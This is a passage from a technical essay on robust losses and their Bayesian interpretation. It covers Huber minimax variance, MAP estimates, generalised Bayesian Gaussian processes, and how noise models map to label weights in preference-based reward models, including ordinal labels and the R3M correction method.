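For an estimator whose loss has slope ψ, the large-sample variance is proportional to E[ψ²] / (E[ψ′])². Under the Huber loss, a contaminated measurement increases this variance most when it lies beyond the threshold k, where ψ² is at its maximum of k² and ψ′ is zero. The increase is the same however the contamination is distributed beyond the threshold.

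One such contamination gives the readings an overall density proportional to exp(−Huber loss). For that density, the Huber estimate is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and no other estimator has a lower large-sample variance. Any other estimator's worst-case variance is therefore at least as large as the Huber estimate's variance under this density.

Because the density must integrate to 1, the threshold determines the share of contamination:

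2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε / (1 − ε),

where φ and Φ are the standard Gaussian density and cumulative distribution. The common choice k = 1.345 corresponds to about 5.8%. The table gives variances as multiples of the sample mean's variance on clean data.

| Threshold k | Contaminated share | Huber, clean data | Huber, worst case | Median, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.60 |
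| 1.345 | 5.8% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 1.11 | 1.71 | 2.14 |

The variance of the sample mean can grow without limit. If 5.8% of the readings have errors of plus or minus 10, the variance is 6.7, compared with 1.29 for the Huber estimate.

The density that the MAP interpretation treats as a belief about the noise is here the hardest case to guard against. Huber had expected that case to have much heavier tails, but a very distant measurement does no more harm than one just beyond the threshold. So someone who knows only that contamination is symmetric and affects at most 5.8% of measurements has a reason to use the same loss as someone who is certain that the noise has the Huber density.

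*Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) notes that if the centre is the quantity of interest, the contamination model makes sense only when contamination is symmetric. This is a serious restriction. If 5.8% of readings lie far out on one side, the Huber estimate with k = 1.345 has a bias of about 0.10 standard deviations, which collecting more data does not reduce. Beyond roughly 130 readings, this bias exceeds the standard error. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, therefore extend the worst-case approach to asymmetric contamination by minimising a combination of bias and variance.

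The sample median minimizes the absolute-value loss. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), it approaches the true value at the best possible rate when fewer than a fifth of the readings are contaminated.

These results apply to estimating a single unknown number. Protection against outliers weakens as the number of unknowns grows. *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) finds that with two readings per unknown coefficient, even the best Huber estimate has an unbounded worst-case variance once contamination reaches 19.2%. With one unknown and many readings, that variance is finite for any contamination level below 100%.

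Kernel regression uses a penalty to control its many unknowns, and robust losses can also be justified there without a heavy-tailed noise model. *Generalized nonparametric regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Kalogridis, 2026) proves that kernel estimates with convex robust losses approach the true function as data accumulate. The errors must be independent of the inputs. For the absolute-value loss, they must also have a median of zero and a positive density at zero. For the Huber loss, they must also be symmetric and meet a mild continuity condition. The errors need not follow a Laplace or Huber distribution. For functions with a given number of derivatives, the estimates converge at the best possible rate.

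### Reading beliefs off a penalty

The MAP reading treats a loss as a noise model and a penalty as a prior, but someone can use the penalty without believing that prior. *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) shows that, under Gaussian noise, the posterior mean for any prior also solves a penalised least-squares problem. Unless the original prior is Gaussian, the MAP reading of that problem's penalty gives a different prior.

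Suppose an unknown x is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and a reading y adds Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is tanh(y). The same function minimises ½(y − x)² + φ(x) for the penalty

φ(x) = ½[(1 + x) log(1 + x) + (1 − x) log(1 − x)] − x²/2

on the interval from −1 to 1. Read as a prior, exp(−φ) is a nearly flat density with its peak at zero. Someone who took the formula for a MAP estimate would attribute to its user the belief that zero is the most likely value. The user in fact believes that zero is impossible.

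Starck, Donoho and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective*, encountered this misreading in cosmology. They had filled gaps in maps of the cosmic microwave background using an absolute-value penalty, which favours solutions with few large coefficients. Critics objected that the penalty assumes a Laplace prior, whereas the background is Gaussian under standard theory. Starck and colleagues reply that the penalty requires only that the coefficients, sorted by size, shrink quickly, as they do in the data. They also point to compressed sensing, where an absolute-value penalty can recover a signal exactly from a small number of measurements when most of its coefficients are zero, even though a Laplace prior describes such coefficients badly.

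These results concern the penalty on the unknown when the loss is squared, so they do not show that an estimate with a robust loss is the posterior mean under some other prior. Gribonval and Nikolova do show that with Laplace noise and a single unknown, the posterior mean is still a penalised least-squares solution, though this fails for some priors when there are several unknowns. Using a squared loss therefore does not prove that someone expects Gaussian noise.

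The warning does apply to the Huber loss in its shift form, which combines a squared loss with an absolute-value penalty on the shifts. An engineer may choose that penalty because it sets most shifts to exactly zero, but a shift drawn from the corresponding Laplace prior is almost never zero. Gribonval and Nikolova note that long lists of Laplace draws are usually not even approximately sparse.

### The case for reporting the mode

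Even with the right prior and noise model, the posterior mode, or MAP estimate, may be a poor estimate. Gribonval and Nikolova cite a compressed-sensing problem in which the coefficients do have a Laplace distribution, yet the MAP estimate performs worse than an estimate with a simple quadratic penalty when measurements are few and noise is low. They also give an example in which the posterior mean can be a poor estimate. The unknown is an angle, so the posterior has several equally good peaks, one full turn apart, and the mean can fall between them, where it is useless.

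The mode also depends on the scale used to express the unknown. In the Bradley-Terry model, an output's strength is the exponential of its score. If the posterior for a score is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the most probable score is 0, but the most probable strength is 0.37 instead of exp(0) = 1.

Textbooks often defend the mode as the limit of a sequence of best guesses. Suppose a guess counts as correct if it lies within some tolerance of the truth and wrong otherwise, a rule known as 0-1 loss. The best guess is then the centre of the interval with the most posterior probability. As the tolerance shrinks, this centre supposedly approaches the mode.

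Bassett and Deride (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, construct a continuous posterior whose mode is zero but whose best guesses go to infinity as the tolerance shrinks. The density has a sharp peak of height 1 at zero and a plateau just to the right of each positive whole number n, with height 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and a width of about 2⁻ⁿ. With a tolerance of 1/8, the interval around zero has probability 0.17 and the best interval on the plateau at 2 has 0.18. With a tolerance of 1/32, the interval around zero has probability 0.052 and the best interval on the plateau at 4 has 0.058.

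This counterexample does not affect robust kernel regression. Bassett and Deride prove that the limit holds whenever the log posterior density is concave. Here it is concave in the function's values at any finite set of points, because the absolute-value and Huber losses and the RKHS penalty are all convex. The defence of the mode is therefore valid for robust kernel regression, but only for someone who accepts 0-1 loss.

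### What the noise model provides

Specifying a noise model, unlike just choosing an absolute-value loss, means making claims about the data that others can check. Laplace noise with a single scale implies that errors are symmetric, equally spread at every input and independent of one another. Repeated measurements can contradict each of these claims.

The model also gives the scale a meaning, so the data can help set it. With scale s, the Laplace density is exp(−|r|/s)/(2s). The factor 1/(2s) offsets the apparent improvement in fit that a larger s would otherwise always bring, and the most probable scale is then the average absolute residual. The sampling method Aravkin and colleagues used to choose the prior scale depends on a likelihood in the same way.

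This estimate of the noise scale is not itself robust. It is 2 for the readings 1, 1, 1, 1 and −9, but rises to 20 if the outlier moves to −99. In a kernel regression, that increase would smooth the whole curve much more heavily. Mateos and Giannakis suggest using the median absolute deviation instead, which a few outliers cannot inflate in this way.

Under Laplace noise, the outlier shifts the posterior's mean and widens the distribution, even though the mode stays at 1. With a noise scale of 1 and a flat prior, the posterior for the five readings has a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.39, compared with 1 and 0.35 without the outlier. Under Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation of 1, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.45 whether the fifth reading is 1 or −9.

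### Changing the loss and keeping the noise model

Generalised Bayesian inference offers a posterior without requiring the loss to represent the noise. It replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss L:

p(f | y) ∝ p(f) exp(−L(f, y)).

If L is the negative log-likelihood, this is ordinary Bayes. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2024), in *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression*, keep the Gaussian noise model and choose a loss that reduces the influence of outliers. The main effect is to replace the noise variance σ² for each reading with

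σ²(1 + (y − m(x))² / c²),

where m(x) is the prior mean and c sets how far from it a reading can lie before the discount becomes large. The posterior stays Gaussian, so it has an exact formula and costs about as much to compute as the standard one.

The generalised posterior discounts an outlier more harshly than a capped loss does. For a single reading of 10, with a prior mean of zero and σ², c and the prior variance all equal to 1, the standard posterior mean is 5, the absolute-value MAP estimate from the earlier one-reading example is 0.5, and the generalised posterior mean is about 0.1. For a reading of 100, the generalised posterior mean falls to about 0.01.

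Altamirano and colleagues compared their method with a standard Gaussian process and with models that assume either Student-t noise, which has heavier tails than Laplace noise, or a mixture of noise types. They altered 10% of the readings in four data sets. When all the outliers lay on one side, their method had a lower average error than the Student-t model on three of the four data sets, which they attribute to the symmetry of the other noise models. On a synthetic data set, the error was 0.63 for their method, 1.06 for the Student-t model and 1.14 for the standard Gaussian process. When there were outliers on both sides, the Student-t model did better on three of the four data sets. On one of these, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.29 for their method.

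Dropping the requirement that the loss describe the noise creates two problems. First, multiplying L by a constant changes how quickly the posterior responds to data, and Altamirano and colleagues describe the choice of this constant as largely unresolved. They avoid the problem by fixing the constant at the value that recovers the standard Gaussian process when c is very large. Second, a rational learner needs a reason to update by this rule other than a belief about the noise. Altamirano and colleagues' reason is that ordinary Bayesian updating can mislead when the noise model is wrong.

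The discount in their method depends on a reading's distance from the prior mean, so a poor prior mean can make good readings look like outliers. They applied the method to the Dow Jones index on a day in April 2013 when a false report of explosions at the White House, sent from a hacked news account, caused a brief crash just after 1 p.m. The method reduced the weight of the crash prices almost to zero. It also substantially reduced the weight of the prices before 10 a.m., which were valid but far from the prior mean, the day's average.

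## What changes when the data are choices between two outputs

Step 2 of the argument extends the kernel theorem from numerical readings to preference labels. Half of the theorem carries over. With a Gaussian process prior and almost any model of choice, a kernel estimate is still the most probable function. But the link between heavy-tailed noise and discounting changes, and the Bradley-Terry model already includes much of the discount.

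### The most probable scores

Let f be the unknown score function, and let label i record that someone chose output aᵢ over output bᵢ. The margin of label i is mᵢ = f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ). Suppose the label has probability F(mᵢ), where F is a continuous, increasing function with values between 0 and 1, and the labels are independent given f. The Bradley-Terry model is the case F = σ. As before, the prior on f is a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance λk.

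The proof follows the one for readings. Let g be the vector of scores for all the outputs that appear in a comparison, and h the scores for any other outputs. The labels depend on f only through g, so

p(labels, g, h) = [Π F(mᵢ)] p(g) p(h | g).

As with readings, the last factor has no effect on the choice of g. The best g minimises

−Σ log F(mᵢ) + gᵀK⁻¹g / 2λ,

where K is the kernel matrix of the compared outputs. Substituting g = Kc turns the last term into cᵀKc / 2λ. By the representer theorem, this is the same problem as minimising

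−Σ log F(f(aᵢ) − f(bᵢ)) + γ‖f‖², with γ = 1/2λ,

over the whole RKHS. The best h is its conditional mean given g, which consists of the values of the kernel estimate at the other outputs. The kernel estimate f̂ therefore gives the MAP estimate at any finite set of outputs that includes the compared ones.

The proof does not use the shape of F. Aravkin and colleagues assume in their version that the maximum is unique, which is guaranteed here if −log F is convex. Otherwise there may be several equally good maxima, each of which solves the kernel problem. Lambley's theorem on modes of whole functions also applies if F never reaches zero, because −log F is then continuous and nonnegative.

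Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, derived the central part of this result for Gaussian noise. They proved that the problem is convex and used the kernel formula to predict scores for new items. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) applies the same combination of prior, Gaussian noise and MAP estimate to choosing a language model for a user.

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows what each label contributes:

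f̂(x) = λ Σ w(mᵢ) [k(x, aᵢ) − k(x, bᵢ)], where w(m) = F′(m) / F(m).

Here w is the label weight. Each label raises the scores of outputs similar to the chosen one and lowers the scores of outputs similar to the rejected one. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, express this with a "dueling" kernel, which treats each pair as a single input:

D((a, b), (a′, b′)) = k(a, a′) + k(b, b′) − k(a, b′) − k(b, a′).

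This multiplied by λ is the prior covariance of the two score differences. For a single label under the Bradley-Terry model with λ = 1, the MAP estimate of the margin is 0.67 when the kernel value between the two outputs is 0. The estimate falls to about 0.10 when the kernel value is 0.9, because the prior makes a large difference between such similar outputs improbable.

The posterior mean of the margin in the first case is 0.73, so the mode and the mean still differ, and the gap can be much larger. Chu and Ghahramani start from an ideal case without noise, in which a label has probability 1 if the chosen output scores at least as high as the other and 0 otherwise. Scores of zero for every output are then consistent with every label and also maximize the prior, so the MAP estimate is zero everywhere, whatever people chose. In the single-label example, the posterior mean of the margin is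 1.13.

The model assumes that a choice depends on the difference between two scores. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* challenges this assumption because people's choices can be cyclical, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. It proposes an alternative that can represent such cycles. The MAP argument would still hold if F were applied to a general function of the pair, but the result would no longer be a reward model that gives each output one score.

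### A choice has no residual

One could create an artificial residual by treating every label as a measurement of 1 for the score difference m and applying a Huber loss to 1 − m. However, a label that agreed with the model at a margin of 3 would then have a residual of −2, so the loss would pull the margin down even though the annotator never reported that it was too large.

A more natural model places the noise inside the annotator's judgement. The annotator perceives a score difference of m + e, where e is random, and chooses the first output if the total is positive. If the noise is symmetric with density q and cumulative distribution F, the probability of that choice is

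P(m + e > 0) = P(e > −m) = F(m).

Any perceived difference above zero produces the same label, so the loss for a choice is the negative logarithm of the cumulative probability F, not of the density q.

The noise may also affect each output's value separately. Chu and Ghahramani add independent Gaussian noise to the two values, so the noise on the difference is also Gaussian. They remark that any other distribution could be used instead, but the noise on the difference may not then have the same shape as the noise on each value. For example, the difference between two independent Laplace errors isn't Laplace, though its tails are close to exponential.

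A single choice can't be extreme in the way that a reading of −9 among readings of 1 is. Suppose five people compare the same two outputs, and four choose A while one chooses B. Without a prior, the Bradley-Terry estimate of A's lead is log 4, or 1.39. At that estimate, the label for B pulls the lead down with weight 0.8 and each of the four labels for A pulls it up with weight 0.2, so the pulls balance. The label for B can't take a more extreme value, and dropping it would make A's estimated lead infinite.

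The estimated lead is 0.84 with Gaussian noise and 0.92 with Laplace noise, but the predicted share choosing A is 80% in both cases. Here the shape of the noise changes only the scale of the scores. It matters when a label contradicts conclusions drawn from other comparisons linked to it by shared outputs or the kernel.

Checking the noise model is therefore harder than in regression, where residuals can be plotted. Suppose 80% of people choose A over B and 80% choose B over C. The score difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences, so each noise model implies a different share choosing A over C: 95.4% for Gaussian noise, 94.1% for logistic, 92.0% for Laplace and 88.9% for Cauchy, which has very heavy tails. Even if the first two shares were known exactly, separating logistic from Laplace noise by two standard errors would take about 500 labels comparing A with C. The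 scale of the noise cannot be estimated at all, because doubling both the noise and all the scores leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Choices also carry less information when one output is much better than the other. Kayal and colleagues note that if scores range from −5 to 5, the slope of the logistic function can fall to about 1/22,000, so even a large change in the score difference would hardly affect what people choose. They nevertheless prove that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal option with about as many choices as it would need numerical readings, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Their algorithm gradually restricts its questions to pairs with similar scores, which a developer training on a fixed dataset cannot do.

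### From noise to label weight

The next table gives w(m) = F′(m) / F(m) for five noise models, each with scale 1. The last combines logistic noise with a 5% chance that the recorded label is the reverse of the intended one, so the probability of a label is 0.95σ(m) + 0.05σ(−m), or 0.05 + 0.9σ(m). *Active Learning with Weak Supervision for Gaussian Processes* (Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2022) uses the same form in a classifier, with Gaussian instead of logistic noise.

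| Noise on the score difference | Loss at margin m | Weight at −1 | Weight at −3 | Weight at −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −log Φ(m) | 1.53 | 3.28 | 6.16 |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Laplace | log 2 − m, for m ≤ 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cauchy | −log(½ + arctan(m)/π) | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Logistic with 5% flips | −log(0.05 + 0.9σ(m)) | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

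For Laplace noise and a positive margin, the loss is −log(1 − ½exp(−m)).

Rescaling the scores changes all the weights, so the useful comparison is within each row. As the margin goes from −3 to −6, the weight nearly doubles under Gaussian noise, stays almost constant under logistic and Laplace noise, halves under Cauchy noise, and falls by 90% with label flips.

The tails of the noise explain the pattern. As with readings, Gaussian tails give a growing pull and exponential tails a constant one. Cauchy tails shrink ever more slowly, so the pull eventually falls like 1/|m|. For a numerical reading with Cauchy noise, it would be about 2/|m|, so the same noise model justifies different discounts for readings and choices.

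*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that other machine learning models can use the same likelihoods as cost functions. Anyone training a neural reward model can therefore use any of these losses, but without a Gaussian process prior they can no longer use the theorem to interpret the result.

### What a Huber-type loss would add

For choices, the counterpart of the squared loss is the Gaussian loss, −log Φ(m), which behaves like m²/2 for labels the model strongly contradicts. But most reward models use the logistic loss, which gives each label a weight of at most 1 and so already limits its influence, as Huber's loss does in regression.

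Suppose a developer replaced the logistic noise with noise that follows Huber's density with threshold 1. That density has exponential tails, so every label with a margin below −1 would have a weight of exactly 1. The contradicting label in the rental example would therefore have slightly more weight than the 0.95 it has under Bradley-Terry. Deriving the loss from Huber or Laplace noise thus gives a reason to prefer Bradley-Terry to the Gaussian model, but not to discount outlying labels more than Bradley-Terry does.

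Methods that go further need a redescending loss, such as those that follow from Cauchy noise or flips. With such a loss, −log F is no longer convex, and the developer must defend a stronger claim about annotators. For instance, the last row of the table is justified only if people record the reverse of their intended choice about as often when one output is far better as when the two are close.

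Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, also distinguish between bounded and redescending losses. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels with the same logistic loss but no separate reward model. They classify DPO's loss as bounded but not redescending. They consider boundedness too weak because they think a robust method should learn the same parameters even when many labels are wrong. That is a reasonable goal if contradicting labels are mostly errors, but the kernel theorem doesn't show that they are.

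### Unusual inputs

A cap on the label weight limits how hard a label pulls on its own margin. How far the scores then move also depends on the two outputs. For a convex loss, adding one label to a kernel fit changes the fitted function by at most

λ · w(m) · √(k(a, a) + k(b, b) − 2k(a, b)),

measured in the RKHS norm, where m is the label's margin after refitting. With the squared-exponential kernel, the square root never exceeds √2, so under the Bradley-Terry model one label can't move any score by more than about 1.41λ. The kernel is bounded, and so is the label's effect.

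Christmann and Zhou (2015), in *On the Robustness of Regularized Pairwise Learning Methods Based on Kernels*, prove that a small amount of contamination has a bounded effect on a pairwise kernel estimate if the kernel is bounded and continuous and the loss is convex and smooth, with bounded slopes. The setting differs slightly from that of a reward model because their estimators compare every data point with every other, whereas annotators see only selected pairs. *On the robustness of kernel-based pairwise learning* (2020) obtains a similar bound using kernels defined on pairs, and also requires a bounded kernel and a bounded slope.

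A typical reward model computes its score as a linear function of the language model's final internal representation of the output. If only this linear layer is trained, with a quadratic penalty, the model is a kernel method with the unbounded kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′, where x and x′ are the representations of two outputs. The square root above is then the distance between x and x′, which can be arbitrarily large.

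Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyse this effect in the Bradley-Terry loss. For the final layer, they show that the size of a label's gradient is exactly

σ(−m) · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖,

where each h is a representation. For the rest of the network they derive an upper bound of the same form, under a smoothness assumption. A label that agrees with the model at a margin of 3 can therefore pull on the final layer as hard as one that contradicts it at −3, if its two outputs are about 20 times as far apart. The effect of a gradient step on the pair's own margin grows with the square of the distance.

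Xie and colleagues found that among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradients still grew strongly with the distance between the two outputs' representations. They then divided each pair's loss by this distance, relative to a running average of such distances. They trained two small language models on 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two outputs higher. The change raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 73.6% for one model and from 75.2% to 77.0% for the other. Most of the gain came from reasoning tasks, where correct and incorrect answers often look alike. Accuracy on those tasks rose from 75.4% to 80.7% and from 71.7% to 76.9%. Clipping the overall gradient, a common way to limit large updates, raised the first model's average only to 72.7%.

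Xie and colleagues did not corrupt any labels, so these gains don't measure robustness to label errors. The gains do show that the distance between two outputs can matter as much as how badly a label fits. From a Bayesian point of view, strong updates for distant pairs are correct if scores differ more between distant outputs. This holds under the linear kernel, which gives the score difference a prior variance proportional to the squared distance.

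The same issue arises for redescending losses. To prove that their method is redescending, Fujisawa and colleagues assume that the language model's gradients are bounded. Without that assumption, a gradient could grow as its weight vanishes.

### Ratings of single outputs

The original theorem applies directly when annotators rate outputs one at a time and the developer fits the ratings by regression. Each rating is a numerical measurement, so it has a residual, and an absolute-value or Huber loss has its usual meaning.

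The benefit is smaller than in the earlier example with a reading of −9, because a rating scale limits how wrong a rating can be. Suppose five annotators rate an answer on a five-point scale, and four give it a 5 while one gives it a 1, the lowest possible rating. The mean is 4.2, the Huber estimate with threshold 1 is 4.75 and the median is 5.

Ratings also break the assumptions about noise. If an answer's true score is 4.8 on a 1-to-5 scale, a rating can be at most 0.2 too high but up to 3.8 too low, so the errors are not symmetric. If some annotators are harsher than others, the errors in their ratings aren't independent either. Comparisons avoid part of this problem, since an annotator who marks both outputs down equally will still choose the same one.

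Annotators can also compare two outputs and report on a continuous scale how much better one is. Each answer is then a noisy measurement of the score difference, and the theorem applies with the dueling kernel in place of k. *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* (2011) reports that such answers led to faster learning than binary choices under ideal conditions. Under adverse conditions, the continuous answers seemed to retain the robustness to human inconsistency that binary choices have.

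### Graded comparisons

More often, annotators pick from a few levels, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Gaussian Processes for Ordinal Regression*, model ordered levels with thresholds that divide a hidden score into intervals. *Beyond Binary Preferences* brings this idea to reward models, using data with seven levels from −3 to +3. The level that an annotator reports depends on the interval into which the perceived score difference falls. With logistic noise, a level whose interval runs from l to u has probability

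σ(u − m) − σ(l − m),

where m is now the modelled score of the first output minus that of the second. Training estimates the thresholds together with the scores.

This probability depends on f only through a score difference, so the MAP proof covers graded comparisons too. Differentiating the log-probability with respect to the margin m gives the pull on the margin, σ(u − m) + σ(l − m) − 1. This always lies between −1 and 1, so the pull is bounded, as it is under the Bradley-Terry loss. Unlike a binary label, a graded label can pull the margin down even when it ranks the outputs in the same order as the model. For example, if "slightly better" covers the interval from 1 to 2 and the modelled margin is 4, the pull is −0.83. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same judgement would push the margin up slightly.

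The ordinal model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. Its wrong margins were also smaller on average, at 0.5 compared with 3.8. The difference in margins is less informative, because the two models may express their scores on different scales. A penalty on the ordinal model's thresholds also restrains its scores, and the Bradley-Terry model has no thresholds.

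*Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports training the ordinal model on deliberately corrupted labels. One set of runs shifted a share of the labels up or down by one level, and another replaced the same share with levels drawn at random. The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of labels corrupted | Shifted by one level | Random level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
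| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Shifting labels had little effect, and accuracy was highest when every label was shifted. This is less surprising given that a shift of one level never reverses a preference. For example, "slightly better" becomes either "better" or "about equal". These runs therefore test tolerance for imprecise grading, not for labels that contradict the fit.

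A random level reverses a clear preference three times out of seven, so about 11% of clear preferences point the wrong way with 25% random labels, and about 21% with 50%. The paper describes performance at 25% as matching the clean baseline. That holds on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, where the average was 0.655 compared with 0.654 for clean data, but on RewardBench accuracy fell by about four percentage points. Accuracy there fell almost as far in a run with shifted labels, so part of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs. At 50%, performance is clearly worse on both benchmarks.

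The tests covered only the ordinal model, so they can't show whether it resists corruption better than Bradley-Terry. They show that a reward model trained with a merely capped loss can learn a good deal from badly corrupted data. Random labels favour neither output on average, so they weaken the majority preference on a pair without reversing it. Annotators who consistently reward confident but wrong answers would all err in the same direction, so their errors would not cancel.

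## Reward models that give each label its own correction

The shift form of the Huber loss allows a separate correction for every reading and penalizes each correction according to its size. A method published in 2024 adds such corrections for preference labels in reward models, which lowers the limit that the logistic loss already places on each label's influence. This makes the method the closest counterpart to the Huber loss in preference learning, and the practice that the Bayesian argument is most likely to justify.

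### Corrections in rankings and classifiers

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, wanted to score items such as videos using comparisons by crowd workers, who may grow impatient in a long session and answer at random. Their model treats each comparison as a number Y, the degree to which a worker prefers item i to item j:

Y = θᵢ − θⱼ + o + e.

Here θ is an item's score, e is Gaussian noise, and o is the comparison's own shift. This is the shift form of the Huber loss, applied to score differences. The method is called Huber-LASSO, after the lasso, a form of regression with an absolute-value penalty.

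Xu and colleagues also show that the problem splits into two steps. The first estimates the outliers from the inconsistency around cycles, the part of the data that no set of scores could reproduce. The second fits scores to the corrected comparisons by least squares.

Suppose workers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and each choice counts as a lead of 1. The leads add up to 3 around the cycle, but the differences between any three scores would add up to 0. Least squares gives all three items the same score and leaves each comparison with a residual of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, Huber-LASSO removes half of the inconsistency, but its objective has the same value whichever comparison it corrects. Identifying the outlier requires more comparisons.

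Counting a choice as a lead of 1 also produces residuals even when the labels are consistent. If workers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, they agree on a ranking, yet each comparison has a residual of one third, because leads of 1 for A over B and for B over C would put A ahead of C by 2, not 1.

*Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) avoids this problem by putting the correction inside the logistic function. If a classifier scores an example z, the probability of a positive label becomes σ(z + γ), where γ is that example's own correction, again with an absolute-value penalty. The objective stays convex, and ordinary software can fit the model by treating each correction as the coefficient of an extra feature.

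In simulations with 500 training examples, when each label in one class had a 30% chance of being flipped, the accuracy of standard logistic regression fell to 80.4%, while the version with corrections reached 84.2%. At a 10% chance the two methods were almost level, and with clean labels the corrections did no harm. A more realistic test used one crowd worker's annotations of people's names in Wikipedia articles. Corrections raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 81.2 to 83.2, while a model with flip probabilities scored 81.2.

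Tibshirani also examined 62 tissue samples, nine of which had labels that biologists had separate reasons to doubt. The method corrected seven labels, all among those nine. Preference data rarely come with such outside evidence. Tibshirani objects to discarding badly fitting examples before training, because an example may fit badly when it is an important exception or when the model's assumptions are poor. Estimating corrections and scores together reduces this problem, but each correction is still based only on a poor fit.

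### How R3M corrects a preference label

Bukharin and colleagues call their method R3M, for Robust Reward Modeling for RLHF. It gives a recorded choice with margin m the probability σ(m + δ), where δ is the label's own correction, and minimises

Σ [−log σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|].

In this section λ is the penalty on corrections, not the scale of the prior.

For given scores, each correction is a separate problem. Increasing δ slightly lowers the first term at a rate of σ(−m − δ) and raises the second at a rate of λ. It pays to go on until the two rates are equal, which happens when m + δ reaches the threshold t = log(1/λ − 1). The best correction is therefore

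δ = max(t − m, 0).

It is never negative, because a negative correction would make the recorded choice less probable and cost something as well.

Training alternates between computing a pair's correction from the current scores and taking a gradient step on the reward model with that correction held fixed. In the rental example, a penalty of 0.75 gives a threshold of −1.10. The label has a margin of −3, so the correction is 1.90, which lowers the label's weight from 0.95 to 0.75.

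Substituting the best correction into the objective removes δ altogether:

loss(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), for m ≥ t

loss(m) = λ(t − m) − log(1 − λ), for m < t.

The second line is linear, with a slope of size λ, and it meets the first smoothly at t. So R3M minimises the logistic loss with its slope capped at λ, and the label weight is the smaller of σ(−m) and λ. A developer could take exactly the same gradient steps by capping the weights at λ, without computing any corrections.

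| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Weight at margin 3 | Weight at 0 | Weight at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | none | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | −1.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

R3M's loss caps each label's influence but isn't redescending, so a label with a margin of −30 influences the model as much as one with a margin of −3. With a penalty below 0.5, R3M also corrects some labels that agree with the model. At 0.1, it corrects every label the model gives a probability below 90%, so a positive correction doesn't mean a label looks wrong. A low cap also exaggerates the majority's lead on pairs that divide annotators.

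### A joint mode without a noise model for the labels

The penalty λ|δ| corresponds to a Laplace prior on the corrections, as with the Huber shifts. With a Gaussian process prior on the scores, the earlier proof for choices also applies here, and a kernel version of R3M would give the most probable combination of scores and corrections.

In R3M, a correction always favours whichever output the annotator chose, so taken literally R3M is not a probability model. With equal scores and a correction of 2, for example, each of the two possible choices would have probability 0.88. Tibshirani fixes the direction of the correction before the label is known, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Both versions produce the same estimate because the penalty treats positive and negative corrections alike, so the Bayesian reading can rely on Tibshirani's version.

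The capped loss on its own has no such reading. If it were the negative logarithm of a probability, exp(−loss(m)) and exp(−loss(−m)) would be the probabilities of the two possible choices and would have the same sum at every margin. With a cap of 0.2, the sum is 1.21 at a margin of 0, 1.29 at 3 and 1.08 at 10, so no constant factor can make it equal 1 at every margin.

A third outcome, declining to choose, could account for the difference after rescaling. But annotators would then have to decline about 6% of the time when the scores are equal, almost never at a margin of 2.5, and 16% of the time at a margin of 10. It is hard to see why people would decline most often when one output is far better.

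Averaging over the possible corrections gives a related but proper noise model. Each choice then has logistic noise plus independent Laplace noise, and the two probabilities add up to 1, but the resulting loss is different. The label weights below are for λ = 0.2.

| Margin | Bradley-Terry | R3M | Corrections averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

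The two treatments of corrections give nearly the same weight to a label that strongly contradicts the model. But averaging out the corrections gives labels that support the model about 70% more weight at a margin of 3 than the other treatment does.

The averaged model also shows what the penalty implies about annotators. At a margin of 3, it predicts that 71% of annotators choose the higher-scoring output, compared with 95% under Bradley-Terry. A Laplace prior with λ = 0.2 implies corrections with an average size of 5, which is larger than the margin. Bukharin and colleagues assume that most labels need no correction, and a developer who agreed would not hold this prior. The Bayesian reading of R3M is formally correct, but it implies that the developer thinks annotators are much less reliable than Bukharin and colleagues assume.

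### What the consistency theorem covers

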